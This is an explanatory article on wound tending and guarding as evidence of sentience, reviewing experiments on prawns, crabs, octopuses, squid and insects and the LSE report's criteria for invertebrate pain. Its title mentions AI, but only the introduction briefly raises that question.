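# Wound tending and guarding as evidence of sentience, in animals and in AI

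## What wound-directed behaviour is and why it is linked to pain

An animal shows wound-directed behaviour when it tends, grooms, rubs or guards an injured part of its body, or avoids using it. Animal welfare researchers count this behaviour as one of several signs that an animal feels pain, and it was part of the evidence behind the UK's legal recognition of crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient. A newer question is whether it could count as evidence of feeling in a robot or a language model.

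The best-known example in crustaceans is an experiment on glass prawns by Barr, Laming and colleagues in Belfast, published in 2008 as *Nociception or pain in a decapod crustacean?* An experimenter took a prawn out of the water, brushed acetic acid onto one of its two long antennae and put it into a small tank. When the acid touched it, the prawn flicked its tail, which normally shoots it backwards out of danger. It then began a slower response, repeatedly pulling the brushed antenna through the small claws on its front legs and pressing and moving it against the side of the tank. It gave the other antenna much less attention. Elwood (2021), in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, recalls that the idea for the experiment came from trout, which rub their lips in the gravel after acid is injected there.

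The argument about pain depends on the difference between the tail flick and the grooming, and explaining it requires a few definitions. Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain or pleasure. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) adds that a sentient animal need not be able to reflect on its feelings or understand those of others. A noxious stimulus is one that damages tissue or threatens to, such as strong heat or acid. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of such stimuli through receptors called nociceptors. It can occur without any feeling. Pain is an unpleasant feeling of the kind that goes with actual or threatened injury.

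That last definition follows the International Association for the Study of Pain, but researchers studying prawns cannot observe the experience it describes. Elwood has also defined pain by its effects, as a non-reflexive response to a noxious stimulus that changes later behaviour. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* gives both definitions. The behavioural one is easier to test, but meeting it would not settle whether a prawn feels anything.

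Researchers look for markers of sentience, which are observable features that make sentience more probable without proving it. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, give a weak example: having nociceptors makes a capacity for pain slightly more probable, just as having eyes makes conscious vision more probable. Wound-directed behaviour is supposed to be a stronger marker.

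### The forms it takes

Barr and Elwood (2024), in *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming*, list rubbing, licking, holding, guarding and limping as wound-directed behaviours. Rats and mice lick a forelimb injected with acid or formalin, and pharmacologists routinely use this licking to test painkillers. An octopus may hold a crushed arm in its beak. Guarding means shielding the wound, as when an edible crab that has lost a claw holds the remaining one over the stump. Limping and disuse are harder to interpret than the other behaviours, since an animal may stop using a damaged limb simply because the limb no longer works.

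Some researchers add autotomy, an animal's shedding of its own limb. Elwood (2023), in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, lists it separately from rubbing and limping among six behavioural criteria, because it too is directed at the injured limb and limits further harm. The crab contracts a muscle, the limb comes away along a ready-made fracture plane, and the break heals quickly. Elwood argues that crabs do not do this only to stop losing body fluid, since they also shed limbs after injections of acid or formalin, on a hot plate, and after electric shocks, where fluid loss is not the problem. He concedes, though, that nobody yet knows whether autotomy is a decision or a reflex. To find out, researchers would have to test whether an animal's other needs can alter it. Until then, it is safer to treat autotomy separately from tending and guarding.

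### From Smith and Boyd to criterion 6

Lists of criteria for animal pain go back some decades. An influential one came from a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics, in a 1991 volume that researchers cite as Smith and Boyd. It had seven items:

1. receptors sensitive to noxious stimuli, with nerve connections to the lower parts of the central nervous system;
2. higher brain centres, especially something analogous to the human cerebral cortex;
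3. nerve pathways from the nociceptive system to those centres;
4. receptors for opioids in the central nervous system;
5. responses that painkillers modify;
6. a response to stimuli painful for humans that is "functionally similar to the human response", in that it avoids or minimises damage to the body;
7. a response that persists, with unwillingness to undergo the procedure again and an ability to learn what precedes it.

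A European food safety panel applied this list in 2005, in a report that shaped the EU's 2010 directive on animals in research. When Birch's team at the London School of Economics (LSE) reviewed the evidence on invertebrates for the UK government, they kept the list's general plan but found items 6 and 7 too easy to satisfy. Against item 6, they pointed out that a person who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away before feeling pain, so the pain cannot have caused the withdrawal. An animal that jerks back from heat avoids damage to its body in the same way, so its withdrawal is not good evidence that it feels pain.

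Birch and colleagues replaced the seven items with eight, the sixth of which concerns wounds. An animal satisfies criterion 6 if it "shows flexible self-protective behaviour (e.g. wound-tending, guarding, grooming, rubbing)" and the behaviour is "of a type likely to involve representing the bodily location of a noxious stimulus".

"Flexible" here means that the animal can respond adaptively to the same noxious stimulus in different ways, depending on the rest of its situation. This does not require planning or reflection. Crump and colleagues, the same five researchers writing a year later, say an observer might see an animal try something else when its first response does not work, or see individuals of one species respond differently. Flexibility alone is too broad a criterion, however. Sea anemones have no central nervous system, yet the presence of another anemone can inhibit their reflexes,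 which is a sort of flexibility.

The second half of the wording excludes such cases. An animal represents the location of a stimulus if it has an internal state that stands for where on the body the stimulus is and guides the response there. Nobody can observe this state directly, so the LSE report uses a behavioural test, which is that the animal should vary its response in a targeted way according to where the stimulus falls. If a crab scratches its mouth after acid touches it there, that alone is not enough to pass, because the crab has not yet shown that it would direct the scratching elsewhere if the acid were elsewhere.

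Wound-directed behaviour is evidence that an animal can locate the stimulus, but it does not require the animal to be conscious of the location. Elwood (2012), in *Evidence for pain in decapod crustaceans*, wrote that prolonged grooming and rubbing indicate an awareness of the site. In his 2023 paper, he put "awareness" in quotation marks and offered the ability to locate the stimulus as a fallback interpretation.

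### Telling it apart from similar behaviour

Withdrawal reflexes are, in principle, the easiest to set aside. They are quick and brief, and they need no brain, since a severed octopus arm still pulls away from a pinch. Grooming an eyestalk goes on well after the stimulus. Barr and Elwood also observed that a prawn sometimes uses one claw and sometimes two, with the joints of the two bending in different ways to reach the same eye. They regard this as too complex and prolonged for a reflex. That is a reasonable judgement, but no one has established how long or how complex is enough. Elwood defines a reflex as a short-term reaction that takes no account of the animal's other motivational requirements. Prolonged grooming is not short-term, but measuring its duration cannot show whether it takes account of those other requirements. The same question makes Elwood hesitate over autotomy.

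Sensitisation is a general increase in responsiveness after injury. Squid with a crushed fin become more reactive to touch all over the body, including on the uninjured side, and researchers have not seen them groom or guard the wound. Sensitisation may help protect an animal from predators, but the animal's behaviour does not indicate where the wound is. Jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, also show sensitisation, so Birch and colleagues did not count it as evidence of sentience.

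Routine cleaning is another possible explanation, and a harder one to rule out. Crustaceans groom themselves anyway, and they have reason to remove acid from an antenna. Puri and Faulkes, two critics of the prawn work, suggested that the animals might merely have been grooming. Elwood replies that one could say the same of rats licking an injected paw, which most scientists accept as a sign of pain. This shows that people treat the two groups inconsistently, though a sceptic could resolve that by trusting the rat test less. His other reply is better. Hermit crabs that left their shells after electric shocks to the abdomen groomed the site of the shock, even though a shock leaves nothing on the skin to clean off. He had not seen this in crabs that came out because someone cracked the shell in a vice or because a rival won it in a fight.

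Motivational trade-offs are a different kind of evidence. The animal gives up something it values to escape a noxious stimulus, and whether it does so depends on how bad the stimulus is and how valuable the thing is. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) describes how crustaceans that hide in dark shelters will abandon a shelter that gives them shocks, and are less likely to leave when they appear to have more to lose by leaving. Such an animal is weighing one need against another, which grooming alone does not show. But it need not register where on its body the shock fell. The LSE report therefore puts trade-offs under a separate criterion, the fifth, and the evidence for an animal may be good on one criterion and poor on the other.

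### The argument from function

Elwood has given the fullest explanation, in several papers, of why wound care might be linked to feeling. The argument starts from the function pain would serve, and its premises are roughly as follows.

Nociceptive reflexes stop damage immediately by moving the animal or the affected part away from the stimulus. Almost all animal phyla have these reflexes.

Premise 2: If pain evolved in some animals as well, it must have done something for them that the reflexes did not.

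Pain adds longer protection and aids recovery. It leads the animal to avoid the stimulus in future, take fewer risks while it is weak, and look after the injury while it heals.

Premise 4: Tending, guarding and sparing a wound do part of that work.

An animal that tends or guards a wound is more likely to feel pain than it would be if it showed only reflexes.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is more open to dispute because it assumes that the unpleasantness of pain itself has an effect. If feeling were a by-product of nervous processing that would have worked just as well without it, pain would have no function. Elwood acknowledges that he is guessing by writing "presumably" when he says what pain is for. The third premise has some experimental support from squid. In a study that Elwood reviews, wounded squid survived attacks by fish less often than unwounded ones, and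 wounded squid given a pain-blocking drug survived least often. So the signals from a wound do protect an animal for some time after it first escapes, though the result cannot show that the squid felt those signals.

There is the same gap between premise 4 and the conclusion, and this is the weak step of the argument, because an animal might tend a wound without feeling anything. Suppose an injury set up a lasting signal in the nervous system that carried the location of the damage and drove grooming until the signal faded. The wound would get the same care, and we can describe this process without mentioning an experience. Crump and colleagues accept that any set of behavioural, cognitive and neural patterns could conceivably occur without sentience, but they hold that demanding certainty would be inappropriate where the risks to welfare are severe.

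It helps to write the inference as a change in odds. Let B be the observation that an animal tends its wounds. Then, by Bayes' rule,

odds of sentience after B = odds before B × P(B if sentient) ÷ P(B if not sentient).

If pain exists to protect wounds, sentient animals should usually be seen protecting them. This argument from function gives much less guidance on how likely an unfeeling nervous system is to produce the same behaviour. To use invented figures, suppose a sentient animal has a 0.9 probability of protecting a wound. If the probability for a non-sentient animal is 0.3, observing the behaviour triples the odds of sentience, but if it is 0.8, the odds rise by only about an eighth. No one has measured either probability, and most of the disagreement about the marker is about the one for non-sentient animals.

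### What a good experiment needs

An experiment cannot close that gap, but it can rule out more mundane explanations. To show that behaviour is directed at a particular part of the body, the experimenter must treat one side, chosen at random, leave the matching part on the other side alone, and record what the animal does to each. Some animals must receive a harmless touch instead of the noxious treatment, since capture, handling and the stroke of a brush might cause grooming on their own. Birch and colleagues note that a 1983 report of octopuses stroking their puncture wounds does not state whether any animals received a sham treatment, whereas a later octopus study compared a crushed arm with a lightly touched one.

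Observation must also continue well past the first seconds, when reflexes occur. Observations of prawns usually last five minutes, while the later octopus study included observations after ten minutes, six hours and twenty-four hours. The person scoring the behaviour should not know which animal or which side received the noxious stimulus, because grooming can be hard to tell from incidental touch and the scorer's expectations could affect the judgement.

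Researchers can use a local anaesthetic to test whether the behaviour depends on signals from the treated spot. If a prawn is only cleaning off a chemical it detects in some other way, numbing the nociceptors should make little difference. Barr and Elwood tested this on the eyestalks of glass prawns, using caustic soda as the noxious stimulus and benzocaine as the anaesthetic, with eighteen animals in each of four groups.

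| First brush | Second brush | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater | Seawater | Effect of handling and touch alone |
| Seawater | Caustic soda | Response to the noxious stimulus |
| Benzocaine | Seawater | Any effect of the anaesthetic itself |
| Benzocaine | Caustic soda | Whether numbing reduces the response |

The third group mattered because benzocaine irritates prawns before it numbs them. The team also counted how often each prawn crossed a line in the middle of the tank, to distinguish the effect of numbing the eyestalk from general sluggishness. They drew tokens from a bag to assign the groups, tossed a coin to choose the eyestalk and watched from behind a one-way mirror. Their description of the method does not mention blind scoring, an omission that matters because the study depends on someone deciding what counts as grooming.

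A local anaesthetic silences nociceptors, so it would reduce grooming whether an animal felt pain or had only nociception. Elwood makes this point and concludes that such effects add little to the case for pain. They are still useful as evidence against the cleaning explanation.

The analysis must also account for the fact that two eyestalks on one prawn are not independent. In *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, Elwood (2025) insists on statistics that treat them as repeated measurements of the same animal, with samples large enough to detect an interaction between treatment and side. This interaction matters because a prawn that grooms both eyestalks more after caustic soda is merely agitated, and the marker is present only if the increase is mainly on the treated eyestalk.

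## Experiments on crustaceans, cephalopods and insects

### The prawn dispute

The 2008 experiment on glass prawns had most of these controls, and researchers have argued about it ever since. Barr and colleagues treated each of 144 prawns twice. They first brushed one randomly chosen antenna with seawater or the local anaesthetic benzocaine and watched the prawn for five minutes. They then applied acetic acid, sodium hydroxide (caustic soda) or seawater to the same antenna, or pinched it with forceps, and watched for another five minutes. This made eight combinations of treatments, with 18 prawns in each if the groups were equal.

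Benzocaine stung at first. Elwood reports that about half the prawns flicked their tails when it touched them, while none did so for seawater. It appeared to have taken effect by the second treatment, since no prawn that had received it flicked its tail at the chemicals or the forceps. Prawns given benzocaine before a chemical also groomed and rubbed the antenna less than prawns given seawater first. Both activities centred on the treated antenna, and the groups swam about the same amount, so neither agitation nor sluggishness explains the difference. The pinch had a weaker effect, since prawns rubbed a pinched antenna more than the other one but did not groom it more, and benzocaine did not significantly reduce the rubbing. Elwood does not mention blind scoring when describing the method.

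Puri and Faulkes (2010), in *Do Decapod Crustaceans Have Nociceptors for Extreme pH?*, tried similar treatments on three other decapods (the group that includes prawns, crabs, lobsters and crayfish), namely the red swamp crayfish, the white shrimp and a grass shrimp. They swabbed one antenna with sodium hydroxide, hydrochloric acid or a harmless control liquid and filmed each animal for ten minutes, with 17 to 24 animals in each test. None of the three species groomed the treated antenna, although the crayfish and white shrimp received solutions six times as concentrated as the grass shrimp did. Benzocaine, which they tried only on crayfish, had no effect either. In recordings from the nerves of severed crayfish antennae, no neuron responded reliably to the acid or the alkali, though the nerves still responded to touch.

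Puri and Faulkes did not conclude that crustaceans lack nociceptors or cannot feel pain. They suggested that the Belfast prawns were only cleaning themselves, because the prawns also groomed after benzocaine, and an anaesthetic should not cause grooming. But the benzocaine's initial sting could explain that grooming.

Elwood denies that this was a replication. Puri and Faulkes had no group that received an anaesthetic and then a noxious chemical, so they could not test whether numbing reduces the response. He also says that their samples were too small and that they wrongly used unpaired tests to compare antennae on the same animal. He writes that their largest sample was less than a tenth of the Belfast one. This is true if their 24 animals are compared with the 288 antennae in the Belfast study, but 24 is 17% of the 144 animals in that study.

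Elwood's complaints about sample size and statistics are weak. Puri and Faulkes used unpaired t-tests to compare how much separate groups of treated and control animals moved, which is correct. They saw no grooming to analyse. If half of all crayfish groomed an antenna after exposure to sodium hydroxide, the chance of seeing none of ten do it would be about one in a thousand. Elwood's objection to the acid is stronger, since hydrochloric acid provokes earthworms much less than acetic acid does, but both teams also used sodium hydroxide.

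The species may differ. In later work by Puri and Faulkes, crayfish tried to escape from a hot probe or held its shaft away from themselves, and neurons in their antennules responded to heat. Crayfish may detect heat as noxious, but not acid or alkali. If so, the null result does not undermine the glass prawn finding, but it is a good reason not to assume that other decapods behave like glass prawns.

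Diggles and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to be skeptical about sentience and pain in fishes and aquatic invertebrates*, complained that nobody had replicated the 2008 experiment and were surprised that the LSE review included directed grooming. Elwood accuses them of cherry-picking because they left out experiments in which crabs responded to acetic acid and formalin. He counts six studies in which decapods react to chemicals that are noxious to mammals. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Elwood ran many of the experiments himself, and he says that many of the critics have links to the fishing industry.

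The complaint prompted Barr and Elwood to publish the eyestalk experiment, which used four groups of 18 prawns. Prawns groomed an eyestalk treated with caustic soda far more than their other eyestalk. Of the 36 prawns that received caustic soda, 28 flicked their tails, while none of the 36 that received seawater did.

The anaesthetic result was less clear. Benzocaine itself set off tail flicks in 32 of 36 prawns, and unlike in the antenna study, it did not reduce the tail flicks caused by caustic soda applied five minutes later. It did reduce grooming, but Barr and Elwood concede that the effect was not large. The most demanding statistical test, of whether benzocaine reduced the response to caustic soda specifically on the treated eyestalk, fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Barr and Elwood suggest that five minutes may be too short for the drug to block the nerves of the eye.

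Barr and Elwood also found that prawns took longer to start moving after caustic soda was applied. Puri and Faulkes had seen grass shrimp move less after caustic soda in one test, but dismissed the result as a false positive when two repeats did not show it. Barr and Elwood now think the effect was real. The comparison is loose, though, because Puri and Faulkes counted how often the animals crossed the middle of the tank, and caustic soda did not change the number of crossings in the eyestalk experiment.

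The eyestalk experiment is also not an independent replication of the antenna study. Barr and Elwood collected the prawns between November 2006 and January 2007, before the antenna study appeared, and used the same species in the same laboratory. The experiment then stayed unpublished for about seventeen years, until critics asked for one like it, which makes it weaker evidence than an experiment planned to test an earlier finding. Nobody outside the laboratory knows whether it has other unpublished results.

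Other studies provide little support for prawns. Tomasik (2017), in *Which Stimuli Are Painful to Invertebrates?*, discusses an experiment by Diarte-Plata and colleagues (2012) on one species of freshwater prawn. The prawns rubbed the area after the researchers cut off or tied an eyestalk, as shrimp farmers do. The anaesthetic Xylocaine tended to reduce the rubbing, but each treatment had only ten animals and many of the differences were not statistically significant.

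### Crabs

The best evidence from outside Elwood's laboratory comes from Dyuizen and colleagues (2012), who injected formalin, a solution of formaldehyde, into one claw of Asian shore crabs. By Elwood's account, the crabs used that claw less in walking, rubbed it with the other claw and their legs, and held it against the shell. A fifth of them shed the claw, and no control crabs did. A claw that no longer worked properly might explain the disuse, but not the rubbing. Cleaning is a less likely explanation here than for the prawns, because the formalin was inside the claw.

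In an experiment Elwood and two colleagues published in 2017, shore crabs scratched at their mouthparts after acetic acid touched them, and held down an acid-treated eye for longer than a control-treated one. They did not respond to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, although mammals rub and groom at length where it touches them. If the crabs were simply cleaning off any foreign chemical, they should have cleaned off capsaicin too.

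McCambridge and colleagues (2016) found that male edible crabs with a claw twisted off shielded the stump with the remaining claw when they competed with other males. Workers in some fisheries cause this injury when they twist off claws and throw the crabs back alive. The researchers compared these crabs with others that had shed a claw, which controls for the loss of the limb itself. Guarding a wound from a rival is closer to the flexibility in criterion 6 than grooming in an empty tank, because the crab is responding to a particular threat.

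The hermit crab evidence has weaker controls. Of 61 crabs that left their shells after shocks to the abdomen, 31 groomed the abdomen. Elwood contrasts these crabs with others that left their shells for other reasons, but the comparison relies on separate observations. The wires also shocked only the abdomen, so the experiment could not show whether crabs shocked elsewhere would have groomed that spot instead.

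The most awkward result for Elwood comes from a morphine experiment he ran with Barr. They injected shore crabs with morphine or water, and five minutes later injected a walking leg with acetic acid or water. Crabs given acid rubbed the leg with their other legs and were more likely to hold it off the ground or shed it, especially at higher concentrations. Morphine changed none of this, whereas in trout it greatly reduces the rubbing that acid causes. Morphine did have other effects on the crabs, which moved less and picked at their mouthparts more even before the second injection.

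Elwood argues that crustaceans may dampen pain through a system that does not depend on opioids. That is possible, but he also admits that researchers would have claimed a positive result as support for pain. The negative result should therefore count somewhat against pain. It does not cast doubt on the rubbing, which the crabs aimed at the injected leg with or without morphine.

### Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid

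The octopus experiments found a wider range of wound care but used few animals. Alupay and colleagues (2014) crushed part of one arm in five octopuses. All five groomed the wound, and three guarded it with other arms. Handling and brief reflexes are poor explanations because the study had a lightly touched control group and lasted a day. The octopuses also had no chemical to clean off the wound. But with only five animals, the result is compatible with a true grooming rate of about half.

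In *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, Crook (2021) injected octopuses in an arm with acetic acid, or with saline as a control. Those given acid groomed the injection site and stripped away the skin there. Stripping the skin is harder to call protective because it enlarges the wound, though it might help remove the acid. Crook also found that octopuses avoid places they associate with injury and, as Undark's *If Insects Feel Pain, Should They Be Protected in Research?* mentions, seek out places with the anaesthetic lidocaine. Those two findings bear on other criteria in the LSE list.

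Kuo and colleagues (2022) reported that cuttlefish also groom skin treated with acetic acid. Squid are the exception; Crook and colleagues (2011) reported that they did not tend their wounds.

### Insects

For decades, many biologists thought that insects did not tend or guard their wounds. In *Do insects feel pain?*, Eisemann, Jorgensen, Merritt and colleagues (1984) wrote that "no example is known to us of an insect showing protective behavior" towards an injured part. They described insects that put their full weight on a crushed foot, and a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it. Later writers repeatedly cited such reports as evidence against insect pain.

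These were anecdotes, and people tend to remember the most grotesque ones. Barrett and Fischer, in *The Era Beyond Eisemann*, reply that research since 1984 has undermined most of the paper's arguments, though they do not argue that insects feel pain. Faunalytics' *It’s Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don’t Feel Pain* also explains a problem with using limping as the test. The forces of walking spread differently through an insect's external skeleton than through a vertebrate's leg, so limping might not relieve an insect's pain even if it had any.

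The anecdotes suggesting that insects do tend wounds were no more rigorous. Observers had reported that moth caterpillars touch a pinched leg with their mouthparts and that cockroaches groom a punctured abdomen. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* that nobody had measured this against a control. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) note in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that a 2022 review had nevertheless credited cockroaches with flexible self-protection.

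Gibbons and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on 82 bumblebees. They held each bee still with a sponge and, in two of the three groups, touched one antenna with a soldering iron for five seconds. The iron was at 65°C for one group and unheated for the other. They balanced left and right antennae across the bees and filmed each bee for 25 minutes, and the four people who scored the videos did not know which treatment a bee had received. These are the average grooming times in the first two minutes:

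| Treatment | Bees | Touched antenna | Other antenna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot iron | 30 | 6.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Unheated iron | 28 | 1.19 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| Handling only | 24 | None touched | 0.57 seconds (average of both) |

Bees in the first group groomed the heated antenna for about nine times as long as the other one. In the second group, the difference in grooming time between the antennae was not statistically significant.

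The effect of heat did not last. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna for 18 seconds on average and the other for 2, and it made no difference whether the iron had been hot. Touch alone was enough to attract grooming over the full period, so the evidence about a noxious stimulus comes only from the first two minutes. Gibbons and colleagues examined nine time windows and, after correcting for multiple tests, found an effect of heat only in this one. They had a reason to look early, because crustaceans also groom most in the first few minutes, but the result needs confirming in new animals because the window was picked out from nine.

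The cricket experiment by Manzi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, goes some way towards that. They gave 40 males and 40 females the same three treatments as in the bumblebee study: a probe at 65°C, an unheated probe, and handling without probe contact. Each cricket received all three in random order and so served as its own control. Each touch lasted five seconds, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?* The team filmed the crickets for ten minutes after each treatment, and the scorers did not know which treatment a cricket had received.

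In Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, the researchers report that crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the treated antenna after the hot probe as in the control conditions, and groomed it for roughly four times as long. After the unheated probe or no contact, they groomed both antennae equally. The response to heat was strongest at the start and tapered off over several minutes. This result is clearer than the one for bumblebees, because a harmless touch did not make crickets groom one antenna more than the other.

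Taylor (2025) reports similar behaviour in a second species in a conference poster, *Assessing Antennal Grooming as a Flexible Self-Protective Behaviour in Two-Spotted Crickets*. Taylor tested each cricket four times over two days and found longer bouts of grooming on an antenna touched with a 70°C probe. The controls included an unheated probe and the untreated antenna, but the poster gives no sample size and does not mention blind scoring.

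Heat leaves no chemical residue, and the unheated probe controls for any dirt on the metal, so routine cleaning is a weaker explanation for the insect results than for the prawn ones. None of the three experiments included a local anaesthetic. All three treated only antennae, so the only evidence about location is that the insects distinguished left from right.

The evidence for flexibility is even weaker. Manzi and colleagues tested crickets under lower and higher stress, and the grooming stayed the same. They present this consistency as a strength, and it does make stress a less likely explanation for the result. But it is not evidence of flexibility in the sense of criterion 6, because the crickets did not adapt their response to the situation.

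## How much the behaviour can prove

### Wound care without a brain

A frog whose spinal cord has been severed from its brain, called a spinal frog, can still wipe an irritant off the right patch of skin. Fukson and colleagues (1980) stimulated the skin of a spinal frog's forelimb, chemically or electrically, and described how a hindlimb wiped it. The hindlimb first moved to an intermediate posture, which was the same wherever the forelimb was. It then straightened at every joint except the hip, and the angle of the hip depended on the forelimb's position.

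Spinal frogs can wipe almost any place on the body and legs, according to *Kinematic strategies and sensorimotor transformations in the wiping movements of frogs* (1989). To do this, the spinal cord has to combine the irritant's location on the skin with the body's current posture and convert the two into muscle commands.

Spinal frogs are a serious problem for criterion 6. They pass the behavioural test that Birch and colleagues use for representing a location, because they aim their response at the stimulus. They also adjust for the position of their own limbs, which the experiments on prawns and insects did not test. Either the spinal cord can represent a location on the body without feeling anything, or an isolated spinal cord has feelings.

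Spinal cord injuries give a reason to think that pulling away from a noxious stimulus is not evidence of sentience. People with complete injuries still pull back a leg when such a stimulus touches the sole of the foot, although they have no sensation there. Brian Key, who denies that fish feel pain, uses this example in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*.

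Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, turn this kind of evidence into a general test. They argue that a response does not require sentience if it also occurs in plants or single-celled organisms, in spinal cords cut off from the brain, in mammals or birds without a cerebrum, or in people who are unaware of the stimulus. Wound care fails this test, because rats without a cerebrum turn to an injury and lick or bite it. Some people who have lost their sense of touch can also identify where on the body something touched them, while reporting that they felt nothing.

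Mason and Lavery go too far in concluding that such responses have little or no value as evidence of pain. Their examples show that wound care can occur without feeling, but it would be worthless as a marker only if it were equally likely with and without feeling. The frog's spinal cord evolved in frogs that had brains, so it is a poor guide to how often animals that never felt anything would evolve to tend their wounds. Mason and Lavery also acknowledge that some researchers think a rat without a cerebrum may feel something. The spinal frog still weakens the marker, because it shows that the machinery for finding and treating a sore spot can be quite simple.

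### What duration, flexibility and drugs add

Unlike intact rats, the rats without a cerebrum stop reacting as soon as the experimenter removes the noxious stimulus, and go back to sitting still or grooming. They do not keep licking the injury or avoid the experimenter afterwards.

Lasting wound care is better evidence of sentience than a brief response. The research organisation Rethink Priorities came to the same view when it reviewed the signs of sentience in invertebrates in 2018 and 2019. Its reviewers counted guarding, grooming and limping as "protective behaviour", typically part of a response lasting hours or days. They gave little weight to immediate withdrawal, which also occurs in comatose patients and resembles the way single-celled organisms swim away from toxins. They reasoned that, for as long as an injured leg hurts, people use the pain to work out which movements are safe.

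Few of the invertebrate experiments meet that standard. Bees and crickets went on grooming after the hot probe was gone, but the effect of heat lasted only minutes. The evidence is stronger for octopuses with a crushed arm, which held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes. Six hours later they had stopped grooming but kept the injured part contracted, and after a day a light touch was enough to make it contract again. Cuttlefish may protect wounds for even longer. Two biologists, one of whom co-wrote the LSE report, saw cuttlefish brush their arms over surgical wounds for days to weeks, but took no measurements.

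Even lasting wound care can be explained without assuming that the animal feels anything. In squid, the nerves from a crushed fin kept firing spontaneously for at least 24 hours. A simple circuit could keep responding for as long as such signals last.

A researcher could test this by checking whether the animal remembers where the wound is. The patients without a sense of touch can respond to a stimulus only while it is present, and cannot use its location after a short delay. If an animal still protected the right spot after the researcher had numbed the wound, it would be doing something these patients cannot.

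Flexibility is also hard to interpret. The spinal frog adjusts its wipe to its posture, so adjusting a movement cannot be enough to prove sentience. A stricter test could require that the animal's other needs affect how it treats the wound, but needs also affect behaviour in rats without a cerebrum, which Mason and Lavery report consume more sugar solution when they are short of food. Mason and Lavery also describe rats with severed spinal cords that learned to hold up a leg to avoid shocks, and then learned to do so faster with the other leg.

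The evidence would be more convincing if an animal found a new way to reach a wound when something blocked the usual one. No one has yet tested this in the prawns, bees or crickets. Elwood replies to the sceptics that the responses of fish and decapods, taken together, clearly involve central processing, but he claims only that pain is "a distinct possibility".

If a drug reduces wound tending, that is only limited evidence that the animal feels pain. A local anaesthetic could reduce the behaviour whether it comes from pain or from nociception alone. Spraying the leaves of the sensitive mimosa plant with the anaesthetic lidocaine even weakens their reaction to a lit match. Morphine acts on the central nervous system, but it also weakens the tail-withdrawal reflex in rats whose spinal cords are cut off from their brains.

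Birch and colleagues consider their eighth criterion, that an injured animal values a painkiller, much stronger evidence. The animal might learn to give itself the drug, come to prefer a place where it can get the drug, or choose the drug over food. Mason and Lavery are unconvinced by a preference for a place, because simple associative learning, which occurs without awareness, could produce it. They would give more weight to an animal learning an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever, but they say researchers have not yet established whether this requires feeling either.

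### What its absence shows

Squid are the main example of an animal that might feel pain without tending its wound. Crook's team removed an arm from each of eight squid and never saw them groom or guard the wound. Some of the squid handled blindfolds close to the injury, so they could reach it.

Birch and colleagues suggest that squid may not register where an injury is, because sensitisation spreads over the whole body and may put the animal on general alert. The squid might then feel something unpleasant without feeling it in any particular place, much as a person with a fever feels ill all over. It might equally feel nothing, so the explanation shows only that a lack of wound care is weak evidence against feeling in such an animal.

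In the invented figures used earlier, 90% of sentient species tend wounds and 30% of non-sentient ones do. With those figures, failing to find the behaviour multiplies the odds of sentience by 0.1 ÷ 0.7, cutting them to a seventh. But if only half of sentient species with squid-like nerves tend wounds, the multiplier is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, and the odds fall by less than a third. The sample was also small, at eight squid. If a third of squid tended their wounds, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing none of the eight do it.

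### How the LSE report combines its criteria

Because no single criterion is conclusive, Birch and colleagues look at how many an animal satisfies. Their eight criteria are:

1. nociceptors;
2. brain regions that integrate information from different senses;
3. nerve pathways connecting the nociceptors to those regions;
4. responses to noxious stimuli that painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own equivalents alter;
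5. motivational trade-offs;
6. flexible self-protective behaviour directed at the site of the stimulus;
7. associative learning about noxious stimuli;
8. valuing painkillers or anaesthetics when injured.

*Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* gives a confidence level, from "very high" to "no confidence", that each group of animals satisfies each of eight criteria. If a group satisfies seven or eight with high or very high confidence, the evidence of sentience is "very strong". Five or six amount to "strong" evidence, three or four to "substantial", and two to "some". With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely".

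For example, there is very high confidence that true crabs meet criteria 2, 4 and 6, and high confidence that they meet 1 and 7. With five criteria met, the evidence is graded as strong. The table shows how leaving out criterion 6 affects this and other grades if the thresholds stay the same.

| Group | Confidence on criterion 6 | Criteria met | Grade | Grade without criterion 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
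| Octopods | Very high | 7 | Very strong | Strong (6) |
| True crabs | Very high | 5 | Strong | Substantial (4) |
| Anomuran crabs (including hermit crabs) | High | 3 | Substantial | Some (2) |
| Cuttlefish | Medium | 4 | Substantial | Substantial (4) |
| Squid | Low | 4 | Substantial | Substantial (4) |
| Lobsters and crayfish | Low | 3 | Substantial | Substantial (3) |
| Caridean shrimps (including glass prawns) | Medium | 2 | Some | Some (2) |

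Octopods, true crabs and anomuran crabs each drop a grade, partly because each group has the lowest count that earns its grade. Losing any other criterion they meet would have the same effect. The glass prawn experiments made no difference to the count for caridean shrimps, since medium confidence does not qualify. These shrimps meet two criteria, which earns only the grade "some", although Nicola Clayton, who wrote the report's foreword, describes the evidence for them as substantial.

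Low confidence means that the evidence is thin or poor, and Birch and colleagues stress that it does not mean the animal fails the criterion. Researchers looked for wound care in squid and did not find it, yet squid have the same low-confidence rating on criterion 6 as nautiloids, relatives of squid that researchers have barely studied. A reader therefore can't tell a negative result from a lack of research by looking at the ratings alone.

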